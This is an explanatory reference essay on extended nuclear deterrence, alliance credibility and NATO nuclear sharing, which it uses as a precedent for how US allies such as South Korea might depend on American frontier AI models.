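# Extended deterrence and alliance assurance as a precedent for relying on an ally's advanced AI

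## What does it mean to shelter under an ally's nuclear weapons, or under its AI?

Extended deterrence is a threat to retaliate, if necessary with nuclear weapons, against anyone who attacks an ally. The United States has made this threat on behalf of other countries since the 1950s, an arrangement commonly called the nuclear umbrella. Under it, rich and technically able states such as Germany, Japan and South Korea have gone without nuclear weapons of their own. Advanced AI is putting the same states in a similar position. The strongest AI systems come from American companies, which the American government can regulate, and each ally has to decide how much to depend on them and how much to build for itself.

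### Deterring an enemy and convincing a friend

Ordinary deterrence protects the country that makes the threat, while extended deterrence protects its ally. The American economist Thomas Schelling illustrated the difference with California and France in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of a 1966 book on military strategy. Nobody doubted that federal troops would defend California, but Schelling had heard Frenchmen doubt that American troops would defend France, or that American missiles would strike Russia for France's sake. A threat to defend one's own territory is believable even if nobody voices it, but a government has to work to make a threat to fight for another country believable, because it might well prefer to stay out when the moment comes.

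The threat also covers non-nuclear attacks. During the Cold War, the United States threatened to use nuclear weapons first in response to Soviet aggression against Western Europe, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Extended Deterrence and Regional Nuclear Capabilities* (2026). Even a limited strike might have escalated to all-out nuclear war between the two countries, and American officials relied on that danger to deter the Soviet Union.

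A protector, the stronger ally that promises to defend a weaker one, has to persuade two audiences. Extended deterrence discourages the enemy from attacking the weaker ally, and assurance convinces that ally that the protector will keep its promise. The U.S. Air Force's doctrine document *Extended Deterrence* (2020) treats the two as closely linked, but one can succeed where the other fails. Trachtenberg points out that an enemy may hold back from attacking an ally that still feels unprotected, so assurance can demand more than deterrence does.

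Denis Healey, a British defence minister during the Cold War, quipped that 5 percent credibility of American retaliation would deter the Soviets, but reassuring the allies took 95 percent. Simple arithmetic supports this. Suppose an attacker stands to gain something worth G, and would suffer damage worth C if the protector retaliates, which happens with probability p. Attacking pays only if G is greater than p × C. If C is the loss of the attacker's cities, say a hundred times G, then any p above 1 percent is enough to deter. The ally cares about p for a different reason. If p is 5 percent and an attack comes anyway, the ally has a 95 percent chance of facing it alone, and it cannot know how the attacker values G and C.

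Allies can also be more confident than adversaries that the guarantor will respond. Santoro and Glosserman (2016), in *Healey is Wrong*, argued that allies by then trusted Washington to respond but worried that China, Russia and North Korea were not convinced it would. A Japanese participant in one strategy discussion was confident that the United States would retaliate but took no comfort from it, saying "I'll be dead."

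Ten years later, allies are again doubting Washington. The Congressional Research Service found no explicit mention of extended deterrence in the 2026 National Defense Strategy, which instead assigns allies "primary responsibility" for their own defence. The Trump administration has said that extended deterrence will continue, but Rühle's *U.S. Extended Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) describes palpable anxiety among allies that it may not. Alliance theory calls this the fear of abandonment, in which the protector fails to help when needed. The counterpart is the fear of entrapment, in which an ally drags one into an unwanted conflict.

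### Who lives under the umbrella, and what they gave up

The United States extends deterrence to "over 30" allies and partners. Most belong to NATO, whose 32 members include two other countries with nuclear arsenals, Britain and France. In the Pacific, it also protects Japan, South Korea and Australia. The limits of this protection are less clear. The United States suspended its defence commitments to New Zealand in the 1980s, after New Zealand changed its policies on nuclear weapons, and a 1979 American law is deliberately ambiguous about what the United States would do if China attacked Taiwan.

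The United States now keeps far fewer nuclear weapons on allied soil to back its promise of protection. *Extended Nuclear Deterrence* (Creedon, 2026) traces these deployments to President Eisenhower's proposal in the mid-1950s to move American nuclear weapons to Europe. By 1966 more than 7,000 were in Western Europe, all under American command. South Korea hosted about 1,000 at the peak, and the last of them left in 1991. A much smaller number of bombs remains at NATO bases, and the only American nuclear weapons deployed in the Indo-Pacific are aboard submarines.

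Allies under the umbrella have also accepted a legal duty. Under Article II of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, which states signed in 1968 and which took effect in 1970, they must not make or acquire nuclear weapons or accept control over anyone else's. This duty binds every party except the nuclear-weapon states, which Article IX defines as those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Under Article III, the other parties let the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked inspectorate, check that nuclear material in civilian use stays there. In exchange they keep the right to peaceful nuclear energy, and all parties promise to pursue negotiations on disarmament. A state may leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests.

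Those articles do not oblige anyone to defend a country that forgoes nuclear weapons. Protection came from separate alliances, but allies linked it to the treaty. During the treaty negotiations, several sought further American guarantees while pledging to stay non-nuclear. Washington had its own reasons to agree, since President Kennedy had warned in 1963, as Creedon recalls, that the number of nuclear powers could reach ten by 1970 and 15 or even 20 by 1975. American officials have defended the umbrella ever since as a way to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

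China, Russia and countries in the Global South dispute this, criticising the guarantees as undermining the treaty, according to van Hooft (2026), *Nonproliferation and strategic stability as US extended nuclear deterrence erodes*. The treaty's members struggle to agree on other matters too. Their review conference deadlocked in May 2026, as it had in 2015 and 2022, this time over Iran, according to Goodman (2026), *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*.

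### Frontier AI and who has it

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. A trained model consists of an enormous set of numbers, called model weights, and anyone who has them and enough chips can run it. Leading American developers keep their weights private and sell remote access. A user in Seoul sends a request to the company's servers and gets back only the answer. The company can therefore end the service whenever it likes, and its government can order it to. The usual legal tool is an export control, which restricts giving goods, software or technology to foreigners. Washington has long applied export controls to AI chips, and in June 2026 it applied one to models. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes how the Commerce Secretary directed the American company Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its two newest models.

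Other developers publish their weights, so anyone can download, run and modify the model. Running a model still takes chips. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, reports that the Chinese company Moonshot launched its Kimi K3 model in July and stopped accepting new subscribers three days later because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. Moonshot's plan to release the weights would let other organisations run K3 on their own machines.

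The United States leads in AI, China is second, and US allies are far behind both. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 percent of the AI computing power installed since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 percent is in China. All other countries, including US allies, share the remaining 18 percent or so. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China and 5 from South Korea. South Korea's science ministry gives higher counts of 59, 35 and 8, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026).

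The allies' lag in months is harder to state because published comparisons set downloadable models against private ones and do not sort them by alliance. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found on December 3 that the best downloadable model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, trailed the private frontier by 93 days. Brookings rates Korean models below the best American and Chinese ones. So a Korean ministry can get within about three months of the frontier by running Chinese weights, but is probably further behind if it insists on Korean ones. The gap is wider in hacking ability, where Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put downloadable models six to seven months behind private ones in October 2026.

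### Three promises to South Korea

An AI umbrella would be a leading AI state's promise to give allies access to its best AI, defend them against AI-enabled attacks and not use its lead against them. The division into access, defence and restraint is this reference's own and appears in no alliance treaty. Allies currently have a patchwork of company programmes and government permissions. South Korea is a good case for working out what each promise would cover, because it has been an American treaty ally since 1953 and has a serious AI industry.

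Access would mean that Korean hospitals, chipmakers and ministries could use the newest American models when American customers do, and would keep them through a diplomatic quarrel. For models too dangerous for general sale, it would mean a place on the list of trusted users. Anthropic released Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws, this way. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) describes the early recipients as 12 partners, mainly American technology companies and banks, plus more than 40 unnamed organisations. Anthropic later planned to add 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), but the Commerce Department kept the power to revoke access.

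Suppose that North Korean hackers use AI to break into the South's electricity grid. They would not need a frontier model. Epoch AI gave the downloadable Chinese model GLM-5.3 security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users, and the model turned them into working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each. If Washington had promised to defend the South, it would give Korean engineers early access to its strongest models, so that they could find and fix holes in the country's critical software before attackers had comparable tools. On Epoch AI's October figure, that head start would be six or seven months, and less against an enemy with strong private models. Washington would also pass on warnings and help with repairs. In the gravest cases it would threaten the attacker with retaliation, the part of the AI umbrella most like the nuclear one.

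Restraint concerns the protector's own conduct. Washington would not threaten to withdraw models to win a tariff dispute, use Korean customers' data to spy on them, or stop Seoul from working on AI with other countries. There is some evidence that allies need this last assurance. Brookings discusses a draft State Department letter, which Reuters reported in August 2026, about Pax Silica, an American-led AI supply chain initiative that South Korea has joined. According to the draft, a country cannot combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with Washington's. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send the letter, but the wording is broad enough to cover a joint project between Seoul, Tokyo and Brussels that has nothing to do with China.

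### Rely, share or build

An ally in South Korea's position has the same three options with AI as with nuclear weapons: rely on its protector, seek a share of control, or build its own.

Relying on an ally is the cheapest option, because the protected state saves the cost of a weapons programme or a frontier AI laboratory. In return, it accepts that its safety depends on another government's decisions. If it grows nervous, the mildest step it can take is to ask for more assurance, such as a clearer statement, a joint exercise or a submarine visit.

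Sharing control gives the ally some role in how the protector's capability is used. Several NATO allies maintain aircraft that can carry American nuclear bombs, which stay under American control. South Korea and the United States have had a Nuclear Consultative Group since 2023. For AI, sharing control could mean keeping a copy of the model's weights in a Korean data centre under agreed rules, or giving South Korea a right to be consulted before its access is cut off. The value of such arrangements depends on what they give the ally of positive control, the assured ability to use a capability when it decides to, and negative control, the assured ability to stop its use.

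Building independently is the hardest option, and the obstacles differ between the two technologies. To make a bomb, South Korea would have to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty or break it, and it lacks the nuclear material, as Bomassi notes in *Questioning the nuclear umbrella*. No comparable treaty bars South Korea from training a frontier model, and its government already funds Korean companies that compete to build strong ones. The obstacle is scale, which depends on the supply of chips. Japan's Noetra project, which is developing Japanese models for robots and industry, plans to run on about 27,500 Nvidia processors and so remains exposed to American law.

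Allies can take partial steps toward self-reliance in both nuclear weapons and AI. A state can acquire the technical means to make a nuclear weapon without building one, which is called nuclear latency. Brookings recommends a similar approach to AI, called modular sovereignty, in which allies would pool money and computing power to build their own capacity where losing access would hurt most, and keep buying American technology elsewhere.

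In practice governments mix the options. South Korea relies on the American treaty, sits in the consultative group and funds its own AI models. This carries a risk that Bomassi identifies in the nuclear case: when allies hedge by building up their own forces, Washington may conclude that they can manage alone and pull back sooner.

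## Why is a promise to defend an ally hard to believe?

Allies hedge because a state risks little by signing a defence treaty in peacetime but could lose its own cities by keeping it in a nuclear crisis. Senior Americans have sometimes admitted that this risk would weigh on them. Freedman (2013) recalls in *The Primacy of Alliance* that Christian Herter, at his 1959 confirmation hearings as Secretary of State, said he could not conceive of a president entering all-out nuclear war unless the United States itself faced devastation. Ten years later, President Nixon called the nuclear umbrella in NATO "a lot of crap" in a National Security Council meeting whose minutes stayed secret for decades.

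Thomas Schelling argued in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that a protector should leave itself little choice but to keep its promise. One of his examples was West Berlin, where about 12,000 Allied troops, 7,000 of them American, were stationed deep inside Soviet-controlled territory. They could not have held the city, but Schelling wrote that they could die in a way that would make it very hard for Washington to stop fighting. Strategists call such a force a tripwire.

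Schelling also argued that a nuclear threat can deter an attacker even if no president would ever calmly carry it out. Any fighting between nuclear powers could become nuclear war through panic or accident, and an attacker must take that risk into account. Freedman thinks that NATO's threat to use nuclear weapons first was credible, to the extent it was, because of this danger. The alliance kept short-range nuclear weapons where a conventional battle could easily have reached them, so a ground war might have turned nuclear whatever the leaders intended.

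### Tying hands and sinking costs

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two ways leaders can make a promise believable. They can tie their hands by setting up a penalty that they will suffer only if they break their word. A president who publicly pledges to defend Seoul, for example, can expect voters to punish a retreat. Leaders can also sink costs by spending money up front that they cannot recover whatever happens next, for instance by mobilising troops.

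Sunk costs can separate serious protectors from bluffers, even though money already spent gives nobody a reason to fight. Suppose a protector that would never fight for its ally still gains something worth 10 if the enemy does not attack. It would build a foreign base that costs 5 as a bluff, but not one that costs 12. An enemy that sees the more expensive base can infer that its builder has more than 10 at stake.

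A public pledge is a different kind of signal, one that ties the protector's hands. The protector loses nothing by it while the enemy holds back, but if the enemy attacks, the prospect of humiliation gives the protector a new reason to fight. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and on average they do better by tying their hands, but doing so makes them more inclined to go to war if the signal fails.

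Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, pointed out that mobilising an army, like many real measures, costs money whatever the outcome and also makes fighting more attractive by raising the chance of winning. Once the model includes both effects, bluffing becomes possible again, so the enemy can't treat an expensive deployment as proof that the protector will fight.

Some evidence suggests that politicians read signals roughly as the theory supposes. *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* (Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon, 2018) reports a survey experiment in which both kinds of signal shaped how members of the Knesset, Israel's parliament, judged another state's willingness to fight. The public responded to both as well. However, survey answers may not match behaviour in a crisis, and the wider evidence is mixed. According to *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*,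 policymakers who send costly signals rarely cite the logic of sinking costs.

Governments also limit how firmly they commit themselves, because a protector that bound itself completely would give its allies the power to take it to war. Article 5 of NATO's founding treaty commits each member to assist an ally under attack with "such action as it deems necessary", which lets a member choose a response far smaller than sending troops.

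### Abandonment and entrapment

Weaker allies have to balance the fear of abandonment by their protector against the fear of entrapment in its conflicts. The American political scientist Glenn Snyder called this the alliance security dilemma in 1984. He wrote that the two fears normally "vary inversely" (quoted in Betts 2025, *Nervous Allies and Trump*). An ally that fears abandonment moves closer to its protector, by hosting its troops or backing it in disputes. Those steps make the protector more likely to help, but they also make it harder for the ally to stay out of the protector's conflicts. Keeping its distance lowers the ally's risk of entrapment but gives the protector less reason to come to its aid.

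Snyder thought the dilemma was milder in the Cold War than in Europe before 1914. With only two great powers, neither could easily do without its main allies, and those allies had no one else to turn to.

When the Soviet Union deployed SS-20 missiles within range of Western Europe in the late 1970s, European governments again began to fear abandonment, and the United States responded by deploying Pershing II and cruise missiles there. According to Betts, European officials worried about whether the American threat was credible enough, while the public was strongly anti-nuclear and more afraid of being caught up in a nuclear war. A measure that reassures officials can therefore alarm the public.

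The two fears can also rise together, which Betts argues happens if President Trump bullies allies and adversaries at the same time. A South Korean planner could reasonably expect Washington to provoke a crisis with North Korea and then decline to share the consequences. Allies also differ in what they want from a protector. *NATO's Nuclear Types* (Herzog 2026) argues that a NATO member's exposure to a nuclear adversary and its relative military spending determine which kinds of deterrence and assurance it puts first.

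### Does letting down one ally frighten the rest?

Schelling believed that a country's commitments are interdependent. On this view, the United States had to stand firm even in places of little value, because a retreat there would lead Moscow to doubt American promises elsewhere. Leaders often apply the same reasoning to their allies and assume that disloyalty to one will lose them the trust of all.

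*What Allies Want* (Henry 2020) tests that assumption against the first Taiwan Strait crisis. In September 1954 Communist China attacked Quemoy, a small island just off its coast that Chiang Kai-shek's government on Taiwan held. American officials worried that pressing Chiang to give up such islands would look like disloyalty. But Britain and other American allies urged Washington to do so, because they feared a war with China more than they minded Chiang's disappointment. In April 1955 President Eisenhower encouraged a withdrawal and offered to station a division of US Marines on Taiwan in return.

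Henry concludes that allies look for reliability, meaning that the protector will neither abandon nor entrap them. This is different from loyalty to every partner, which can damage other alliances if taken too far. A protector that fights for one ally's marginal claims may look reckless to the others, who could suffer in the resulting war. Henry's later book, *Reliability and Alliance Interdependence*, extends the argument with five case studies of American alliances in Asia and the Pacific.

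Simón (2021), in *H-Diplo Article Review 1063*, accepts Henry's finding about the crisis but doubts that it applies widely. Washington signed its defence treaty with Taiwan only in December 1954, three months after the shelling began, and deliberately left unclear whether the treaty applied to the fighting. It is therefore debatable whether giving up the islands would have broken a promise. Simón also notes that Henry's theory covers crises but not how allies judge a protector's commitment to others in peacetime, which arguably matters more for their view of extended deterrence. An ally may even tolerate a protector's unreliable behaviour in a distant region if the protector's forces remain available in the ally's own region.

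The problem is harder when several enemies have nuclear weapons. Sohn (2026), in *Redesigning Extended Deterrence in the Third Nuclear Age*, imagines the United States showing nuclear restraint in the face of Russian coercion in Europe. South Korea and Japan might then doubt that the United States would act differently in Asia, while a forceful nuclear response in Asia could alarm the Europeans. Henry's distinction helps here, since each ally needs to know how Washington would behave towards that ally, but the difficulty remains because allies have to infer this from how Washington treats others.

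### How much belief is enough?

Denis Healey said that American retaliation needed only 5 percent credibility to deter the Russians, but 95 percent to reassure the Europeans. Freedman traces these figures to Healey's 1989 memoir. Two short inequalities show how both figures can be right about the same promise.

Take the enemy first. As in the earlier arithmetic, G is its gain from a successful attack and p the chance of retaliation as it sees it, but L now stands for the damage it would suffer. Suppose also that retaliation robs it of the prize, so that it either gains G or loses L. An attack is a bad bet when pL is greater than (1 − p)G, which rearranges to:

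**p > G / (G + L)**

If G is 1 and L is 19, the threshold is 1/20, or 5 percent. It is this low because the harm from nuclear retaliation would far exceed the gain from any conquest. This fits Freedman's history of the Cold War. Freedman argues that a general terror of another major war held leaders back more than any specific threat did, so even a doubtful American promise could be enough.

The threshold rises when the enemy cares more about the prize or expects a milder response. If G rises from 1 to 5, the threshold rises from 5 to about 21 percent. If G stays at 1 but the enemy expects to lose only 4 from a limited response, the threshold is 20 percent. According to Santoro and Glosserman, China, Russia and North Korea believed they had more at stake in their own neighbourhoods than the United States did and could force the United States to back down, even with a limited nuclear strike.

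The ally makes a different calculation. Let q be the chance of a crisis in which it needs help, r its trust (the probability it assigns to the protector's helping), and H the harm it suffers if the protector abandons it. By relying on the protector it accepts an expected loss of q(1 − r)H. Let C now be the cost of becoming independent, which includes the protector's anger as well as the price of the weapons. The ally keeps relying on its protector while:

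**q(1 − r)H < C**

Suppose q is 0.1 and H is 100, so the expected loss without protection is 10. If independence costs 3, the ally stays under the umbrella as long as r is above 0.7. If independence costs only 0.5, r must be above 0.95, Healey's figure. If independence costs more than 10, the ally stays even if it has no trust.

If Moscow and an American ally both put the chance of retaliation at 40 percent, Moscow is deterred, but the ally begins to consider building its own bomb. That chance is eight times what it takes to deter Moscow, but well short of the 70 percent the ally needs when C is 3. Their responses differ because Moscow is weighing a modest gain against ruin, while the ally is weighing possible ruin against the cost of a weapons programme.

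Much therefore depends on C. Betts lists what goes into it for a state that builds nuclear weapons:

- the money
- the risk of alienating the Americans and losing the alliance altogether
- a dangerous period in which the enemy may strike before the weapons are ready
- criticism and sanctions for leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The protector controls part of this. It can hold on to an ally by earning trust, or it can make independence more painful.

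An ally that stays may therefore still be unhappy. Freedman suggests that most European governments during the Cold War privately knew there were no guarantees, but found it simpler to say they were reassured. Only France under de Gaulle acted fully on its doubts. More recently, Freedman has observed Europeans taking Trump's assurances literally, although these give little indication of what he would do in an emergency. Sohn finds a similar gap in South Korea, using former Pentagon official Brad Roberts's distinction between "sufficiency" and "satisfaction". American officials judge their forces sufficient to deter North Korea, but South Koreans may still not be satisfied with them.

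The numbers above are illustrations, and the inequalities leave out several things that matter:

- **Harm despite help.** The model assumes that the ally suffers nothing if the protector keeps its word. Retaliation after a nuclear strike on Tokyo would not bring back anyone in Tokyo.
- **Perfect independence.** It also assumes that an ally's own arsenal works at once and removes the danger entirely. Building one takes years, and a small arsenal may not deter a much larger enemy.
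- **Entrapment.** Suppose reliance also carries an expected loss of 1 from being dragged into the protector's wars, and independence would remove it. With C at 3, the ally then needs r above 0.8 instead of 0.7. If the protector becomes less dependable and more aggressive at once, as Betts fears, r falls while the trust required goes up.
- **A fixed chance of crisis.** The model treats q as given, although successful deterrence lowers it. If q falls from 0.1 to 0.01, an ally with C at 0.5 needs r above only 0.5. In principle, an ally that was sure the enemy had been frightened off would hardly need to trust the protector at all.

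### Treaties and foreign bombs

A protector might try to make its promise to defend an ally more believable by placing nuclear weapons on the ally's territory. In *Signaling Alliance Commitments*, Fuhrmann and Sechser (2014) asked whether this protects an ally better than simply announcing a commitment to defend it. In Fearon's terms, a public treaty mainly ties the protector's hands, while a foreign deployment sinks costs.

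They used declassified documents and other historical sources to list the 23 publicly known foreign nuclear deployments between 1945 and 2000. They then examined violent military challenges to states around the world between 1950 and 2000 and estimated whether having a nuclear-armed ally, or hosting its weapons, made a challenge less likely. Their statistical model accounted for other influences on the risk of attack, including non-nuclear allies, a state's own nuclear weapons, geography, political alignment and type of government.

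Having a nuclear-armed ally protected states far better than an ordinary military alliance did, but hosting foreign nuclear weapons made no statistically detectable difference. Fuhrmann and Sechser concluded in a summary of the research, *To help allies, send security guarantees, not nuclear bombs* (2014), that the case for keeping American nuclear weapons in Europe was particularly weak. The result agrees with Fearon's prediction that leaders do better by tying their hands than by sinking costs.

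The finding that stationing weapons in an ally's territory gives it little or no extra protection needs some caution. Protectors have tended to send weapons where they saw the most danger, such as West Germany and South Korea, so the weapons may have helped if those countries were attacked no more often than safer ones. Controls for geography and political alignment only partly correct for this. With only 23 deployments and few attacks, the data could also easily miss a modest protective effect. The finding about alliances has a similar weakness. The United States signs defence treaties with countries it already has reasons to protect, so enemies may be responding to those reasons rather than to the treaty.

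Critics have also questioned the use of statistics to study nuclear weapons. The historian Francis Gavin did so in 2014, and Fuhrmann and Sechser defended the method in a joint reply with the political scientist Matthew Kroenig. A historian can examine why leaders held back in a particular crisis, which a data set of attacks cannot record, but statistical studies include the quiet years and unremarkable allies that case studies tend to skip.

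Research on conventional troops suggests that the size of a deployment may matter more than its presence. *The Truth About Tripwires* (2021) notes that North Korea did not invade South Korea in 1949, when a substantial American force was there, but did in 1950, when only a small one remained. The article also argues that a large British force in Belgium before July 1914 would have deterred Germany and prevented the First World War, although nobody can test that claim. The Korean comparison is imperfect too, because Mao won the Chinese civil war between the two dates and Stalin approved the invasion. Still, it is evidence against Schelling's hope that a few soldiers can deter an attack simply because they would die in it. A large force can stop the attacker from winning, which strategists call deterrence by denial, whereas a small tripwire force only makes punishment more likely.

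None of these studies measured whether the allies felt safer. Because a government's private beliefs can't be observed, Narang (2014), in *When Nuclear Umbrellas Work*, tried to infer them from behaviour. Using data on defence pacts from 1950 to 2001, Narang found that non-nuclear allies spent less on defence and were less likely to seek a bomb when their treaty with a nuclear power had more precise obligations and stronger military institutions. Narang reads this as a sign of trust, since detailed treaties take effort to negotiate and carry out and so signal that the protector is committed.

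However, lower defence spending may not mean that people feel protected. In a doctoral dissertation that combines a survey experiment with observational data, Sorg found that foreign deployments, both nuclear and conventional, reduced citizens' sense that their country needed more defence but did not necessarily make them feel better protected. An ally that spends little may trust its protector, or it may have decided that its own efforts would make no difference.

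## How does NATO nuclear sharing work, and how much control do allies get?

Some NATO allies have more than a promise of American nuclear protection. Since the 1950s their air forces have trained to drop American nuclear bombs, and four of them still do so from home bases where the bombs are stored in vaults beneath the aircraft shelters. Governments call this nuclear sharing. Its value to an ally depends on the ally's share of positive control (being sure of using a weapon) and negative control (being sure of blocking its use).

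Two governments that share a nuclear weapon cannot each have both positive control (certainty that they can fire it) and negative control (certainty that they can prevent its firing), because if one is certain it can fire, the other cannot be certain of preventing it. Suppose Washington and Bonn share a single bomb. If either government can fire it alone, both have positive control and neither can stop the other. If firing requires both, each has a veto, but neither can be sure of being able to use the bomb. If Washington alone decides, it has both kinds of control and Bonn has neither.

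An ally that fears abandonment wants positive control, so that the bomb will work even if Washington is afraid to use it, while one that fears entrapment wants a veto over its use. Betts notes that Europeans wanted both during the Cold War, and NATO has spent seven decades trying ways to satisfy both demands.

### When allied crews held the bombs

President Eisenhower expected any war in Europe to turn nuclear quickly, so his administration allocated hundreds of weapons to allied air forces. American law required the United States to keep custody of them. Under a plan that NATO's council adopted after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, the warheads were to stay apart from the aircraft and missiles until the president released them. According to *Nuclear weapons sharing, 2023* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues), at least one American custodian had to be with the weapons at all times,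 while the host country guarded the site.

In 1960 members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw nuclear weapons for Congress, toured 15 installations in eight countries to see how nuclear sharing worked. At one airfield they found German jets on routine peacetime alert with American nuclear bombs aboard and German pilots in the cockpits. The only American safeguard was one enlisted man for every one or two planes, and his instructions for stopping an unauthorised take-off were unclear or impractical. In 1959 a visiting congressman had found a British officer holding both keys to a Thor, a medium-range missile that was supposed to need one British and one American key. Pentagon officials showed no interest when they heard about it.

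The investigators called the system "fictional" custody. They worried that a deranged individual, a group of rebellious colonels or the host government might seize the weapons. They also found that the Pentagon had signed some stockpile agreements outside the proper legal channels without telling Congress.

Betts considers this the closest any state has come to giving allies positive control over its nuclear weapons. West Germany could physically have launched a handful of American bombs without permission. Washington could still launch the rest of its arsenal without asking Bonn, so neither had a reliable veto over the other. Eisenhower did not see this purely as a lapse, because he wanted the Europeans to take over most of their own defence eventually, with the United States keeping "titular possession only" of the weapons it gave them.

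Betts finds no sign that the arrangement eased European strategists' doubts about American promises. This is weaker evidence than it seems that loose controls fail to reassure allies, because few people outside the military knew how loose the controls were. An allied government can hardly reassure its voters or frighten Moscow with a capability that the United States officially denies exists.

### Coded locks

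President Kennedy took office soon after the inspection and temporarily halted the delivery of nuclear weapons to allied forces. In August 1961, during the Berlin crisis, he asked Defence Secretary Robert McNamara for urgent measures to tighten control of the weapons already in Europe. The resulting study found that those in American hands were adequately protected but recommended steps to prevent the seizure of those assigned to allies, according to the National Security Archive's *The U.S. Nuclear Presence*.

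Engineers solved much of the problem with the permissive action link, a coded lock on or inside the weapon. An ally that seized a locked bomb could load it and fly it to the target but could not detonate it without the American code. *White House Briefing For Joint Committee On Atomic Energy* (1962) records that on 1 May 1962 officials told senior members of the committee that Kennedy had decided to resume sending weapons to allied forces. Modern locks take codes of 6 or 12 digits and disable the weapon after too many wrong attempts.

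Early locks may have offered less protection. Kristensen and colleagues repeat a well-known claim by Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear command, that the unlock code was all zeros until 1977. But Blair was describing Minuteman missiles in American silos, so his claim is poor evidence about the bombs in Europe.

The locks let the United States arm allied aircraft with nuclear bombs while keeping the final decision on their use. They also took away what little independent capability the allies had, at a time when growing Soviet forces were making the American promise to defend them harder to believe.

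### A fleet that nobody could agree to command

The Multilateral Force was an attempt to give allies a greater share in NATO's nuclear forces. General Lauris Norstad, NATO's supreme commander under Eisenhower, had hoped to make the alliance as a whole "the fourth atomic power", and in 1960 officials considered putting 300 Polaris missiles under the control of the NATO council. Under Kennedy and Johnson, the allies spent several years debating a jointly owned fleet of nuclear-armed vessels with mixed crews. Most would have been surface ships, so that Europeans could play a larger part, but these would have been easier for the Soviet Union to sink than submarines.

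The larger problem was who would decide to fire. If every member had a veto, one reluctant government could stop the fleet from firing. If a majority could decide, it might order a nuclear launch that the United States opposed, and the United States could still face Soviet retaliation.

Suppose, for illustration, that five members, including the United States, vote on whether to fire, and each would favour firing in 80 percent of the crises that matter, independently of the others. If the vote must be unanimous, the fleet fires in 0.8⁵ of those crises, or about 33 percent. If three votes are enough, it fires in about 94 percent, but in about 16 percent of all these crises it fires over American objections. Real governments would influence one another, which would raise the chance of unanimity, but no voting rule can make the fleet dependable for Europeans while preserving an American veto.

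The Multilateral Force could not have prevented entrapment either. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter pointed out in 1961 that joint control of a NATO force would neither guarantee a response nor stop the American bomber command from acting alone. Betts thinks the plan, which was abandoned by the mid-1960s, lasted as long as it did because it let diplomats show they took the allies' fears seriously without settling who decides.

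### The Nuclear Planning Group

NATO turned instead to consultation through the Nuclear Planning Group, founded in 1966, where its members' defence ministers discuss nuclear policy, plans and exercises. According to Warsight's *Strategic shift* (2026), the group began with four permanent members (the United States, Britain, Italy and West Germany) and three rotating seats, and opened to every participating ally in 1979. France has never joined. The United States permanently chairs the High Level Group, a body of officials that advises the ministers.

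The allies negotiated what consultation would mean in a war before the Nuclear Planning Group existed. Under the Athens guidelines of 1962, the United States agreed to consult them before using nuclear weapons if time permitted, and they accepted that the opportunity might be "extremely limited". Under later procedures, governments would give special weight to the views of the countries most directly affected, those that supplied the warheads or aircraft or whose territory the weapons would be launched from. Allies that participate more therefore have more influence, but they don't have a veto, and American officials held throughout that no president would accept one.

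The Non-Proliferation Treaty then made the American veto a condition of nuclear sharing. Moscow's main demand was that West Germany have no control over nuclear weapons. In 1966, Soviet negotiators made clear that they did not object to consultation, planning and training within NATO, and the Americans assured them that the United States would never give up its veto over the launch of its own weapons. The two sides wrote the treaty's first two articles to fit that understanding. Over the past decade, Russia has accused NATO of breaching both articles, which is hard to reconcile with Moscow's part in drafting them.

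In 1968, Secretary of State Dean Rusk told the Senate that the Non-Proliferation Treaty would no longer govern transfers of nuclear weapons once the allies had decided to go to war. On this American reading, a US officer could lawfully hand a bomb to a German pilot in wartime. In peacetime, the treaty still rules out arrangements like the German alert jets of 1960.

### What a host country has today

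After the Cold War, the United States withdrew its ground-launched and naval tactical nuclear weapons from Europe, leaving about 700 air-dropped bombs there. That number had fallen to 180 by around 2007. The Federation of American Scientists (2026), a research group that tracks nuclear arsenals, now estimates that 100 to 120 B61 bombs are at six or seven bases. The table combines the 2023 estimates by Kristensen and colleagues with the aircraft that Alberque (2026), in *FT article on expanding NATO nuclear sharing*, lists for each base.

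| Base | Estimated bombs | Aircraft at the base |
|---|---|---|
| Kleine Brogel, Belgium | 10–15 | Belgian F-16s |
| Volkel, Netherlands | 10–15 | Dutch F-35As |
| Büchel, Germany | 10–15 | German Tornados |
| Ghedi, Italy | 10–15 | Italian Tornados |
| Aviano, Italy | 20–30 | American F-16s |
| Incirlik, Turkey | 20–30 | No resident combat aircraft |
| Lakenheath, Britain | Unknown; presence unconfirmed | American F-15Es and F-35As |

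Only about half of these bombs, 40 to 60, are at bases where the host country's pilots would deliver them. Alberque writes that Turkey left the delivery mission in 1995, but Arms Control Association's *U.S. Plans Review of Force Posture in Europe* (2026) still lists it as a reserve participant.

Hosting US nuclear weapons requires several agreements with Washington. One covers the exchange of nuclear information, another covers storage, custody and release, and a third sets out procedures between the two air forces. The air force agreements have code names, such as Pine Cone for Belgium and Toy Chest for the Netherlands. Other allies, including Poland, Denmark and the Czech Republic, host no weapons but support nuclear missions with conventional aircraft under a scheme called SNOWCAT.

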